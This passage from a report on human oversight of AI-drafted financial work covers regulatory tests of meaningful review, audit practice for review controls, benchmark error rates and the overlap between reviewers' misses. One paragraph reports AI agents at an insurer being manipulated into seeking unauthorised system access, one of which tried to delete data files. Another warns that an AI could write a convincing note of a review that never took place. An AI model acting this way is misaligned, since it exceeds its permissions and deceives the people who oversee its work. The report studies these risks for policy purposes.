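It also matters when in the workflow a person reviews the work. Responding to the consultation, Ramasamy proposed that multi-agent systems should have fixed points where human review is feasible and "genuinely effective". In the importer's case, the compliance officer could check the list of accounts before the AI system writes anything. Adding the sister company would then take a few minutes, rather than the afternoon it takes to send back a finished narrative. But adding more reviewers may not help much, because three approvals may catch little more than one if each reviewer assumes that the next will look properly.

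US bank supervisors also start from the consequences of failure. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, wrote a framework for its examiners on AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, with more direct human oversight and independent testing. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

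The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework itself with AI assistance, and adds, "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human." Like FINRA's minimum record of a name, a message and a date, that sentence shows that an approval took place. It gives even less detail than FINRA requires, since it leaves out the reviewer's name and what they checked.

### The tests compared

The British Act is missing from the table because it leaves "meaningful" largely undefined.

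| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | California | EU AI Act | Financial Stability Board draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Able to change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | Competent, trained and aware of the system's limits | Sufficient ability |
| **Authority** | To change the decision | To make or change the decision | To disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | To intervene |
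| **Information** | All relevant data | The output and other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output | Enough to assess the output |
| **Time** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only as part of "necessary support" | Not a separate requirement |
| **Incentive** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Awareness of automation bias | Measures that reward good review |
| **Proof** | Record of who takes part and when | Not part of the definition | System logs | Analysis of overrides and of reviewers' effectiveness |

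All four tests require the reviewer to have competence and authority, which are also the easiest requirements to document. A bank can show a job description, a training certificate and a policy that allows staff to reject a draft. The tests differ most on what information the reviewer must consider. Under the European guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and California's test includes analysis of other relevant information, so a reviewer who read only the AI output would fail both. The AI Act concentrates on understanding the output, and an adviser could fully understand the pension letter without knowing about the wedding.

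None of the four sets a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would make little sense, because a two-line reminder and an eight-page recommendation need different amounts of work. But if a test ignores workload, a firm can give its adviser every other item in the table and still assign more letters than anyone could check. At forty letters in a 35-hour week, the adviser has at most 52 minutes for each one, before any meetings or calls. That may be enough time to check the questionnaire against the notes of three meetings, but probably not to check every charge and assumption as well.

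The requirements for proof are even weaker. Under the European guidelines, a firm records that a person took part and at what stage. The AI Act's logs can help reconstruct what the system did, but they need not show what the reviewer considered or compared. Only the Financial Stability Board suggests assessing how good the reviewers are, and firms don't have to do so. Devin, another respondent to the consultation, proposed requiring evidence for each decision in which a firm relies materially on AI, with lighter requirements for administrative and incidental uses.

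### Drafts and decisions

Most of the binding tests would not apply to either of the report's two running examples. The pension letter recommends a transfer, but the client decides whether to make it. Article 22 and its British successor cover decisions about individuals, so they probably don't apply to the letter itself. They could apply if the firm automatically refused to serve the client, or if it used a risk score to set the terms of an insurance policy.

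The suspicious activity report is harder to classify. Data protection law doesn't protect the importer, which is a company, but it does protect the owner and the individuals who sent the money. Filing a report may lead to an investigation, but the bank doesn't decide the outcome. If the bank closes a person's account because of the AI system's risk score, Article 22 becomes much more relevant, and so does the SCHUFA judgment if another company calculated the score.

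California's rules cover decisions to provide or deny certain services, including loans and bank accounts. They do not cover letters of advice or reports to the authorities. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the customer information that financial firms handle under federal privacy rules, so even some lending decisions are exempt.

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include pension advice. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A tool that indexes loan files might qualify for this exemption, but not if it profiles the applicants.

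The non-binding guidance covers drafting and summarising instead. The Financial Stability Board includes document summarisation and review among the uses of AI it lists, and its practices apply in proportion to the risk. The OCC's framework also covers drafting, though its example of internal drafting assistance suggests that examiners will often treat it as low-risk. That is appropriate for a meeting summary that nobody relies on, but not for one that lists a married client as single, because that summary determines what the adviser recommends. Devin's distinction works better here, since it depends on how heavily the firm relies on the output. The list of uses that would need stronger evidence includes both customer outcomes and compliance determinations.

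### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. Green compared what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use automated advice. The policies assume that a reviewer can recognise and correct a bad recommendation, but Green concluded that people mostly cannot do this reliably, even when they have the authority. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and when the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

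In an experiment for the European Commission, participants followed discriminatory AI advice about as often as fair advice, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part, about what institutions do with the requirement, applies somewhat differently in finance than in government. A financial firm usually remains liable for a bad pension letter no matter who signed it, which limits how much false comfort the approval can provide. This limit is weaker for suspicious activity reports, because the customer never sees the report, nobody sues over the missing sister company, and a well-documented process may satisfy an examiner. An ineffective review of these reports could therefore continue for years.

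Removing the oversight rules would not solve this. Uber's drivers won because the law did not accept a token review, and without that law they would have had one less way to challenge the software. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

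A bank could adopt the requirement for evidence without the public vote. Before introducing the drafting system, it would have to show that its compliance officers can find the omissions the system tends to make. If they can't, the bank would need to change the system, give the officers better information or not use AI for the task. The Financial Stability Board asks firms to assess their reviewers, but it does not make successful review a condition of using the system.

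Better Markets made a related complaint in response to the draft. It said that firms with a commercial reason to move quickly can choose from a voluntary list, so the list may become something that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". The usual defence of voluntary guidance is a good argument against prescribing the same review for everyone, but it doesn't justify letting a firm use the review it has chosen without testing it at all. The defence is that a small insurer's letter-drafting tool and a global bank's trading agent need different controls, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date.

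### Setting rules instead of checking outputs

Some respondents to the consultation argued that people are better at setting rules for AI systems than at checking their outputs. The draft already allowed for this. It describes "human-in-command" oversight, where people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits, and another form that uses software to monitor the AI and alert a person to problems. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the recommendations as a response to the limits of human review at scale. Philip Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

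The pension letter shows the appeal of this approach. An adviser who reads forty letters may remember one client's wedding and forget another's. A firm could instead bar the system from using a questionnaire more than a year old until someone has confirmed the client's circumstances. This rule would catch the mistake however busy the adviser was. The person writing the rule can spend a week on it, consult colleagues and test it on old files, which no adviser can do for every letter.

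But people make mistakes in rules too. The importer's report was incomplete because someone had set the search to look back only ninety days. A careless officer might miss one sister company, but a setting like that hides every one whose suspicious activity is older. Setting rules works best for errors the firm has already seen or can imagine. To find the others, someone still has to examine individual cases, or at least a sample of them.

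The rules also have to limit what the system can actually do. DIGIT describes a case study from the final guidance in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems they were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A written instruction does little to limit an agent that can act against it. Technical restrictions, such as withholding access to the payment system, are stronger, but they cannot prevent an agent from writing a bad letter with information it is allowed to see.

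For decisions about individuals, the law partly limits this approach. A manager who sets a lender's credit policy has not considered each applicant's data, and so would not satisfy the European guidelines on Article 22. The lender would have to rely on one of the exceptions. If that exception is a contract or consent, the lender would still have to let a person intervene when the applicant asks. Ramasamy's proposal keeps both kinds of work by limiting what agents may do and setting fixed points where people review what they did. In the pension firm, that could mean applying a rule about old questionnaires to every letter and having an adviser spend the time saved on the assumptions that no rule covers.

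## What auditors accept as evidence of a review

Long before AI systems drafted financial work, US auditors had to work out how much a signature proves. Managers at public companies check the accounts their staff prepare and sign to show that they did so. Auditors must judge whether those checks would catch an error, and their regulator expects them to examine much more than the signature.

### Officers' certification and managers' checks

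Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's controls, the procedures that keep its reports accurate. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if they did so wilfully.

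A chief financial officer can't check every ledger entry. An officer who certifies the accounts without knowing that a clerk recorded a payment twice has not lied. The Act therefore also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an independent auditor must examine those controls too.

Many of these controls consist of one person reviewing another's work. A *management review control* is a manager's check of financial information for misstatements. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) gives comparisons of spending with the budget and reviews of estimates as common examples. Like the adviser with the pension letter, the manager works from a summary that someone else compiled. That person is often under pressure, and may play down bad news to meet an earnings target, for instance.

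### Practice Alert No. 11

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies and inspects their work. After three years of finding poor audits of controls, its staff warned in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

Auditors can't infer from clean accounts that a review works either, because there may have been no errors for the manager to catch. They have to test the review itself. The staff gave the example of a company with four branches. Every month, each branch's controller, or head of accounting, compares expenses such as wages and utilities with the forecast and the previous year. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, then discusses the results with the officer.

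The auditor considers whether the threshold for investigating differences is low enough. Suppose an error of $500,000 would matter to investors, but controllers investigate only differences above $450,000. Two errors of $400,000 could then go uninvestigated, even though together they exceed $500,000. The auditor also considers the level of detail in the review, because an overstatement at one branch and an understatement at another can cancel out in the company's total.

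To find out how the controller investigates differences, the auditor picks some of the monthly reviews, obtains the information the controller used and repeats the analysis. This can reveal a difference that the controller should have questioned but didn't, which FINRA's minimum required record could never show. The auditor also follows the controller's inquiries through to any correction, and may sit in on meetings with the chief financial officer or read summaries of them.

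The reviewer needs the competence to recognise a misstatement and the authority to act on it, which most official tests of human oversight also require. Auditors can judge both partly from dealing with the controllers, and they learn more that way than from a job description.

Finally, the auditor tests whether the information under review is complete and accurate. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who tested a manager's review of a report but not the query that extracted its data. The ninety-day limit in the importer's case is the kind of query setting this test would cover, although PCAOB standards don't cover suspicious activity reports.

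### What inspectors found

PCAOB staff cited 2010 inspections of eight large audit firms, which found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%) the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The two failures are connected because auditors who trust a company's controls check the figures less. Inspectors found less serious problems with the work on controls in another 16% of the audits. Later inspections found similarly high levels of deficiencies.

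These are failures by auditors, and some of the managers' reviews may have worked well. The percentages cover every type of control, with no separate figure for management reviews. But the staff named poor testing of management reviews among the most frequent failings, and said that some auditors had relied too heavily on these reviews without asking whether they addressed the risk of error.

### Guidance on AI in financial reporting

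Practice Alert No. 11 appears to remain current. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* still listed it in December 2025, and *Archived Standards and Guidance*, the PCAOB's list of outdated and superseded documents, did not include it in July 2026. The alert gives the staff's views and is not a rule, but the auditing standard it explains, now called AS 2201, is binding. The PCAOB's agenda as of November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no project to amend that standard.

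The same agenda shows that staff guidance on companies' use of AI in financial reporting is still only planned. PCAOB board member Christina Ho had said a year earlier that the agency had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). A related provision has already taken effect, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. It covers the reliability of electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a bank statement in a downloaded file (PCAOB, 2025).

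COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting, finance and audit associations, offers more detailed guidance. Its framework is the one companies most commonly use to assess their controls over financial reporting. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need evidence. It also distinguishes between two ways of approving the same work.

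Suppose an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the result using only the AI output, the company is relying on the AI and needs evidence that the system works. That evidence includes the prompt, configuration and model version, a justified sampling method, and a record of how staff resolved exceptions. If a person instead repeats the matching for some or all entries and documents the work, COSO does not count this as reliance on the AI, and the company may need less evidence.

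COSO allows a manager to approve entries based on the AI output alone. But that approval can't serve as evidence that the output is right, so the company has to show another way that the matches are accurate.

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, issued its own practice aid in October 2026. The aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The AICPA has not yet added its detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. The audit firm Deloitte, in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. This advice is sensible, and it suggests that practice has not settled.

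### Two signed reconciliations

A reconciliation explains why two records of the same thing differ. Suppose a US insurer's AI system drafts the month-end reconciliation for the bank account that pays claims. On 30 September, the insurer's ledger shows $2,400,000 in the account and the bank statement shows $2,610,000. The system attributes the $210,000 difference to 12 cheques that the insurer has issued but recipients have not yet cashed. This is a common explanation, and the figures add up to the cent.

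But one of the cheques, for $90,000, does not exist, because a clerk entered a payment to a repair company twice. The AI system matched one entry to the bank's record, found nothing to match the other and classed it as an uncashed cheque. As a result, the ledger understates the insurer's cash by $90,000 and overstates its claims costs by the same amount.

Here are two files that the controller might leave behind:

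| | File that would fail | File that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign-off** | Controller's name, 4 October | Controller's name, 4 October |
| **What triggers inquiry** | An unexplained difference above $25,000; there was none | Any single item above $25,000; there were three |
| **Investigation** | A note reading "Reviewed, no exceptions" | Controller looked up the three cheques, found only two, asked the clerk about the third and corrected the ledger |
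| **Competence and authority** | Qualified accountant who can correct the ledger | Qualified accountant who can correct the ledger |
| **Information** | The AI system's summary and list of cheques | The bank's own statement and the payment system's record of cheques issued, whose completeness the insurer had tested |

The sign-off, the controller's qualifications and the $25,000 threshold are the same in both files, but in the failing file the threshold applies only to differences that the AI system left unexplained. A system that readily offers plausible explanations will rarely trigger it. An auditor who repeated the work would look for the $90,000 cheque in the payment system and find that nobody had issued it.

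If all 12 cheques had been real, the failing file would have looked the same. It should still fail, because nothing in it suggests that the controller would have noticed a false cheque. The passing file would show that the controller had looked up three cheques and found all three, which is evidence of a review even in a month with nothing to correct.

A review that auditors accept can still miss errors. The controller looked up only the larger items and would have missed a duplicate entry for $20,000. Redoing a random sample of the AI system's matches can also easily miss errors. If 3 of 400 matches were wrong and the controller redid 25, the chance of finding any of the errors would be about 18%.

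Checking the items on a list also can't reveal what the list leaves out. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI system recorded expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system failed to record the monthly expense. The team caught the omission in its month-end variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones, and then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a controller's review of the system's logic. The compliance officer in the importer's case had no similar expectation of which accounts the report should cover.

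### The complaint about paperwork

Companies have long complained that auditors' demands for evidence produce paperwork instead of better reviews. The fullest account is the interview study by Fogarty and colleagues. The Center for Audit Quality, an AICPA affiliate, commissioned it jointly with the research arm of an association of financial executives. Between April 2018 and October 2019, the researchers held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with those companies' auditors.

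Most interviewees thought Sarbanes-Oxley had improved financial reporting. But company staff said that auditors kept asking for more documents about each review, with little or no added benefit. A detailed account of a judgement raised new questions, and answering them took more documents. Many blamed PCAOB inspections, which had led auditors to assume that inspectors would treat an undocumented step as not done. Some audit files even recorded which school the reviewer had attended. Staff at smaller companies tended to be the most frustrated, because hiring even a few people to handle the documentation could be a significant cost.

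Fogarty and colleagues agree with the PCAOB's staff about signatures, writing that initials on a document show that the reviewer saw it but give no evidence of the quality of the review. They differ from the staff on what auditors should rely on instead. They would have auditors interview the people involved in an estimate and attend the meetings where managers debate it, which they think can reveal more than calendar invitations and slides. They admit that managers might settle the matter privately beforehand and then repeat the discussion for the auditor.

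The study is good evidence that companies resented the paperwork, but weaker evidence that it was useless. The companies volunteered to take part and bore the costs they complained about. The researchers interviewed no regulators or inspectors, and did not measure whether managers with more documentation caught fewer misstatements. The PCAOB's inspection figures don't settle the question either, because they show that auditors lacked evidence, but not that gathering more would have made the accounts more accurate.

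The complaint is most convincing for judgements. A manager who must decide whether a business has lost value can write six pages of reasons for what is still a guess, and writing more won't improve it. The complaint is much less convincing for the reconciliation, where the controller needs only a few lines and the records of three cheques, all of which the check itself produces. COSO makes a similar point about records of AI controls, writing that "the goal is traceability, not paperwork". The pension letter involves both kinds of work. An adviser can trace the client's marital status to the meeting notes in a minute, but must use judgement to decide whether the client should give up a guaranteed income.

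AI also makes written explanations less reliable as evidence of review, because the system that drafted the reconciliation could, within seconds, write a detailed and convincing note of a review that never happened. An auditor who suspected this would learn more by repeating the check or by testing whether the controller catches a deliberately planted error.

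## The errors found in AI drafts of financial work

How much a reviewer has to catch depends on how often AI drafts are wrong and how visible the mistakes are. Researchers have measured the frequency of mistakes much more thoroughly than their visibility. The best models of late 2026 still lose about 30% of the marks on difficult financial questions, but a typical AI-written investment memo contains at most a few wrong statements among dozens of correct ones.

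### Scores on financial tasks

The company Vals AI tests AI models on a benchmark, a standard set of questions based on the work of junior financial analysts. On 19 November 2026, its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.47%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.75%. A firm can't avoid errors simply by paying more for a model. Inkling 2 Small scored 67.54% at 18 cents a question, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 a question.

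Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes the version of the test used in June. A model might be asked to compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's manage their inventory. It had two hours to search company filings and the web, and could use a calculator. Three other AI models then marked the answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks were "dealbreakers", facts or figures so important that an answer without them scored zero. Other omissions and mistakes lost only part of the mark.

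A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 69% of the answers were right. In June the best model scored 57.86% with partial credit, but no model answered more than about 46% of the questions perfectly. The best scores were above 70% for finding and summarising facts in filings, and no higher than 23% for building financial models or comparing the prices paid in past takeovers.

An answer that loses a mark is not always clearly wrong. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The marking scheme required a plain no for both years. The AI answered that Centene owed nothing as a single company but owed rebates in particular states, including $87.5 million that it paid in Missouri. A reviewer who knew that the rules apply state by state might prefer the AI's answer. The benchmark also covers only public companies and questions with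 one correct answer, whereas a pension recommendation depends on private notes and a good deal of judgement.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AI models can build a complete financial model from source files and a business scenario, a task that would take a human expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 led in October with 76.67%. When it built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong input. A reviewer who clicks through the workbook would therefore see mostly sound formulas, many of them producing wrong results. The overall score also includes marks for colour-coding and number formats, which make a workbook easier to use, so it doesn't measure correctness alone.

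Questions about long documents give similar results. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.19%, on Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a test on long credit agreements. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had stopped improving. A plateau that far below 100% may mean the remaining questions are very hard or that some are ambiguous.

### Few wrong claims, many flawed documents

Scores on single questions don't show how many finished documents contain an error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies. The task resembles that of the earnings reviewer, one of Anthropic's templates. The agents wrote each memo using only the company's official documents for one quarter. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the same documents.

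The documents contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of a memo's n claims has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The memos by Codex, OpenAI's agent, averaged 63 claims, of which 1.77% were wrong, so about 68% of its memos would be expected to contain an error. The actual figure was 37% because the errors clustered, with six or more in 25 of its 360 memos. Clustering helps reviewers who check the rest of a memo after finding one mistake.

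When people rechecked 200 of the claims the software had marked as contradicted, they agreed with it on 188. But the paper has blank placeholders where the results of a similar check on supported claims should be, so readers can't tell how many errors the software missed. The count also weights trivial and serious errors equally. The models in the study date from mid-2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

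### Errors sorted by how a reviewer could find them

Researchers usually classify errors by their cause or by the knowledge needed to recognise them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), for example, separates formatting errors and missing values from misused financial terms and from faulty reasoning across sections of a document. Classifying errors by where the evidence of them can be found is more useful to someone about to sign. An expert may spot a misused term immediately but can't tell from a letter alone that the client's file contains a newer questionnaire.

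Most of the examples below come from two studies. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen et al., 2026) examined 190 wrong answers by AI agents to financial questions. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White et al., 2026) gave three agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. The table starts with the errors that take the least searching to find.

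| Error | Documented example | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty calculation | An agent calculated −27 + 21 = −6, then reported that Citibank's pension expense would rise by $6 million | Redo the sum |
| Unjustified recommendation | An agent called 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations the majority and drew a reassuring conclusion about its cash needs | Compare the conclusion with the draft's own figures |
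| Invented reference | None in these two studies | Look up the reference |
| Wrong figure | Claude Opus 5.5 turned $542 in a JPMorgan table of deferred pay into $0.54 million | Compare the figure and its unit with the source |
| Source that does not support the claim | GPT-6 Astra reported one firm's 256 shares as the holding of the whole Point72 group, which had 2,854,645 | Read what the figure in the source refers to |
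| Out-of-date document | An agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024 | Check whether a newer document exists |
| Omitted fact | A Codex memo listed Home Depot's comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", but the company had reported 0.8% | Search the source files |

Rechecking the arithmetic catches few of the errors in AI drafts. In Guan and colleagues' classification, 1% of the wrong answers came from arithmetic or sign errors, while 76% came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. The exact shares are uncertain because a single AI model assigned the categories and nobody checked them, but the gap is wide enough that it is probably real.

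A reviewer also has to check that a number comes from the right table, not just that it appears in the source. Asked about Walmart's international operations, one agent took its figures from the wrong table and reported that income outside the US had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The figures it took were in the filing, so to catch the mistake a reviewer had to read the table's heading and know that the question called for a different table.

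A reader can catch some errors by comparing figures within the draft, without opening a source file. In its section on the latest quarter, the Home Depot memo gives total sales of $39.7 billion but building materials sales of $52.8 billion. One product line can't have higher sales than the whole company, so the larger figure must cover the full year.

Invented references should be among the easier errors to catch, because software can check whether a cited document exists and contains the quoted words. *FinReasoning* (2026) lists fabricated citations among the known risks of AI financial writing, though the best-known cases come from court filings and consultancy reports.

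Unjustified recommendations are the least measured of these errors, even though the recommendation is the most important part of the pension letter. Luo and colleagues told their agents not to give ratings or price targets, and Vals AI chooses questions that don't allow competing interpretations. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell whether a client should give up a guaranteed income.

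### Why omissions are the hardest to find

A reviewer who checks every figure on the page will eventually reach a wrong one. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page shows the reviewer where to look.

Suppose the 22 transfers to the importer came to $96,000, and the importer sent $94,200 abroad within a day. It spent the remaining $1,800 on a bill for its sister company, the one missing from the AI draft. The system could describe this in two ways:

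- "The customer sent $94,200 of the $96,000 abroad within a day and paid a $1,800 bill for another company with the same owner."
- "The customer received $96,000 and sent nearly all of it abroad within a day."

Both sentences are true, and the shorter one reads better. A compliance officer who checked every word of it against the bank's records would find nothing wrong. The officer would discover the $1,800 payment only by opening the account, adding up the outgoing transfers and asking where the rest of the money went. That might take ten minutes and would lead to the sister company. If that payment had not been made, nothing in this account would point to the sister company, and the officer would have to search the whole bank for other accounts with the same owner and look back further than ninety days.

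The statements in a shorter summary are quicker to check, but the summary is more likely to have left something out. Looking for omissions takes longer when the file is larger, however short the summary is. The officer can't treat every omission as a mistake, because a summary has to leave out most of the file. Deciding whether each missing item matters takes knowledge of the case.

The Home Depot omission was unusually easy to catch because a reviewer can check the statement "not disclosed". Luo and colleagues counted as errors all 132 cases in which Codex wrongly described figures as undisclosed. But their method checks only the claims a memo makes, so it misses relevant facts that the memo never mentions. The finding that around four in ten memos contain an error therefore excludes such omissions, and the true share of flawed memos may be considerably higher.

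To count silent omissions, someone must first list what a good draft should contain. Vals AI does this with its marking checks, and found in June that models often missed core details that an analyst would include. The same seems to hold for personal finance. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announced the results of a benchmark that the investment firm released with Vals AI on 13 November. A bank could write a similar list for its compliance officers, with "other accounts under the same owner" near the top.

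### Whether better models make review easier

Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to see. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. They use the term "right number, wrong account" for a number that matches its source but refers to the wrong company, period, unit or concept, such as the 256 Point72 shares. A reviewer who only checks that each figure appears in the filing will miss these errors. The other failures are mostly wrong digits, faulty arithmetic and inadequate sources.

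| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures checked | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Other failures | 1.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Requested answers the agent declined to give | 17.4% | 17.8% | 3.3% |

Claude's rate of "right number, wrong account" errors was 58% lower than that of DeepSeek, a cheaper model, and its rate of other failures was 81% lower. As a result, the wrong-account errors, which are less visible, made up 82% of Claude's failures but 68% of DeepSeek's. GPT-6 Astra was in between, at 77%.

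A reviewer who only matches figures to their sources can miss figures that refer to the wrong thing. If the reviewer corrected every error except these, about 15 wrong figures in every 100 would remain in DeepSeek's work and about 6 in Claude's. The client is better off with Claude, but the review contributes less, removing less than a fifth of Claude's errors compared with about a third of DeepSeek's. To contribute more, the reviewer would have to check what each figure refers to, which is slower and takes more expertise.

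Zhu and colleagues compared three agents at one time and declined to rank them. Claude and GPT-6 Astra refused to answer more often than the third agent, which may have spared them some errors. Refusals also help the reviewer, who can see them. Many of the questions were deliberately tricky. Questions about the combined holdings of groups like Point72 made up 11% of the test but produced 44% of the "right number, wrong account" errors. The pattern might be weaker in routine work. The study also does not measure how people behave when errors become rare, which experiments on reviewers address more directly.

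A second AI system could take over some of the checking, but the evidence so far is mixed. Guan and colleagues gave an AI judge 357 answers from AI agents, with a record of how the agents had reached them, and it accepted 120 of the 190 wrong ones. The judge was a small, older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a current one might do better. Their own system, which combines the same model with fixed financial rules and access to the underlying tables, accepted only 21 of the wrong answers. But it also rejected 65 of the 167 correct ones, so a person relying on it would lose much of the time saved to investigating false alarms.

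## How much a review step can catch in theory

The number of errors that survive review depends on how many drafts there are, how often they are wrong and how often the reviewer notices. If an AI system writes N drafts, a share p of them contain a material error, and the reviewer's detection rate is d, then on average

residual error = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a pension firm's AI system drafts 1,000 letters and 4% of them contain an error. An adviser who catches 60% of faulty letters will catch 24 of the 40, and the other 16 will go out to clients. Review therefore cuts the share of faulty letters from 4% to 1.6%. The firm could reduce this to 0.8% by halving the system's error rate or by raising the adviser's detection rate to 80%.

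Both percentages are illustrative, though 60% is plausible. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in scientific papers.

### A second reviewer

Suppose a manager reads every letter after the adviser. If the manager finds 60% of the 16 remaining errors, 6.4 pass on average. If the manager tends to miss the same things as the adviser and finds only 20% of the errors, 12.8 pass, and the firm pays for a second full round of review that removes about three errors.

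Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two checkers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The misses are independent when ρ is 0, and two equally good checkers miss exactly the same errors when it is 1. If the adviser and the manager each miss 40% of errors when working alone, the share they both miss is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, so 12.8 errors out of 40 correspond to a ρ of about 0.67. The manager would still catch 60% of errors in a solo test, so testing reviewers one at a time would not reveal that their misses overlap.

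Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they don't influence each other. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are wrong figures that everyone catches, and the other 20 are omissions that any reviewer has a one-in-five chance of catching. Each reviewer's detection rate is still 60%. On average, the adviser misses 16 omissions and the manager, working in another building, finds 3.2 of them, so 12.8 pass again. A third similar reviewer would find fewer than three more. The firm would do better to give the manager a different job, such as reading the meeting notes for facts missing from the letter.

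Different versions of a program can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of a program, and at least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115.

Reviewers also influence each other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found that second inspectors in a laboratory task spent less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, although the pairs still found more than people working alone. In hospitals, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks their rules required, but only about 1% were fully independent. Checks in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's result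 did not significantly reduce medication errors. A manager who opens a letter that already shows the adviser's approval is in much the same position as that second nurse.

### An AI checker

Many firms will be tempted to use another AI model as the checker instead of the manager, because it costs less. Its usefulness then depends on how well it finds the errors that the drafting system makes. A checker might find 60% of errors in general but only 20% of those made by a system with the same weaknesses.

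Suppose such a checker reads the letters before the adviser does and finds 8 of the 40 errors, leaving 32. If the adviser still finds 60% of those 32, 12.8 errors remain. But if the adviser relaxes after seeing "AI check passed" and finds only half of them, 16 remain, as many as with no checker.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested directly for shared weaknesses, using questions about medical images. AI models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was.

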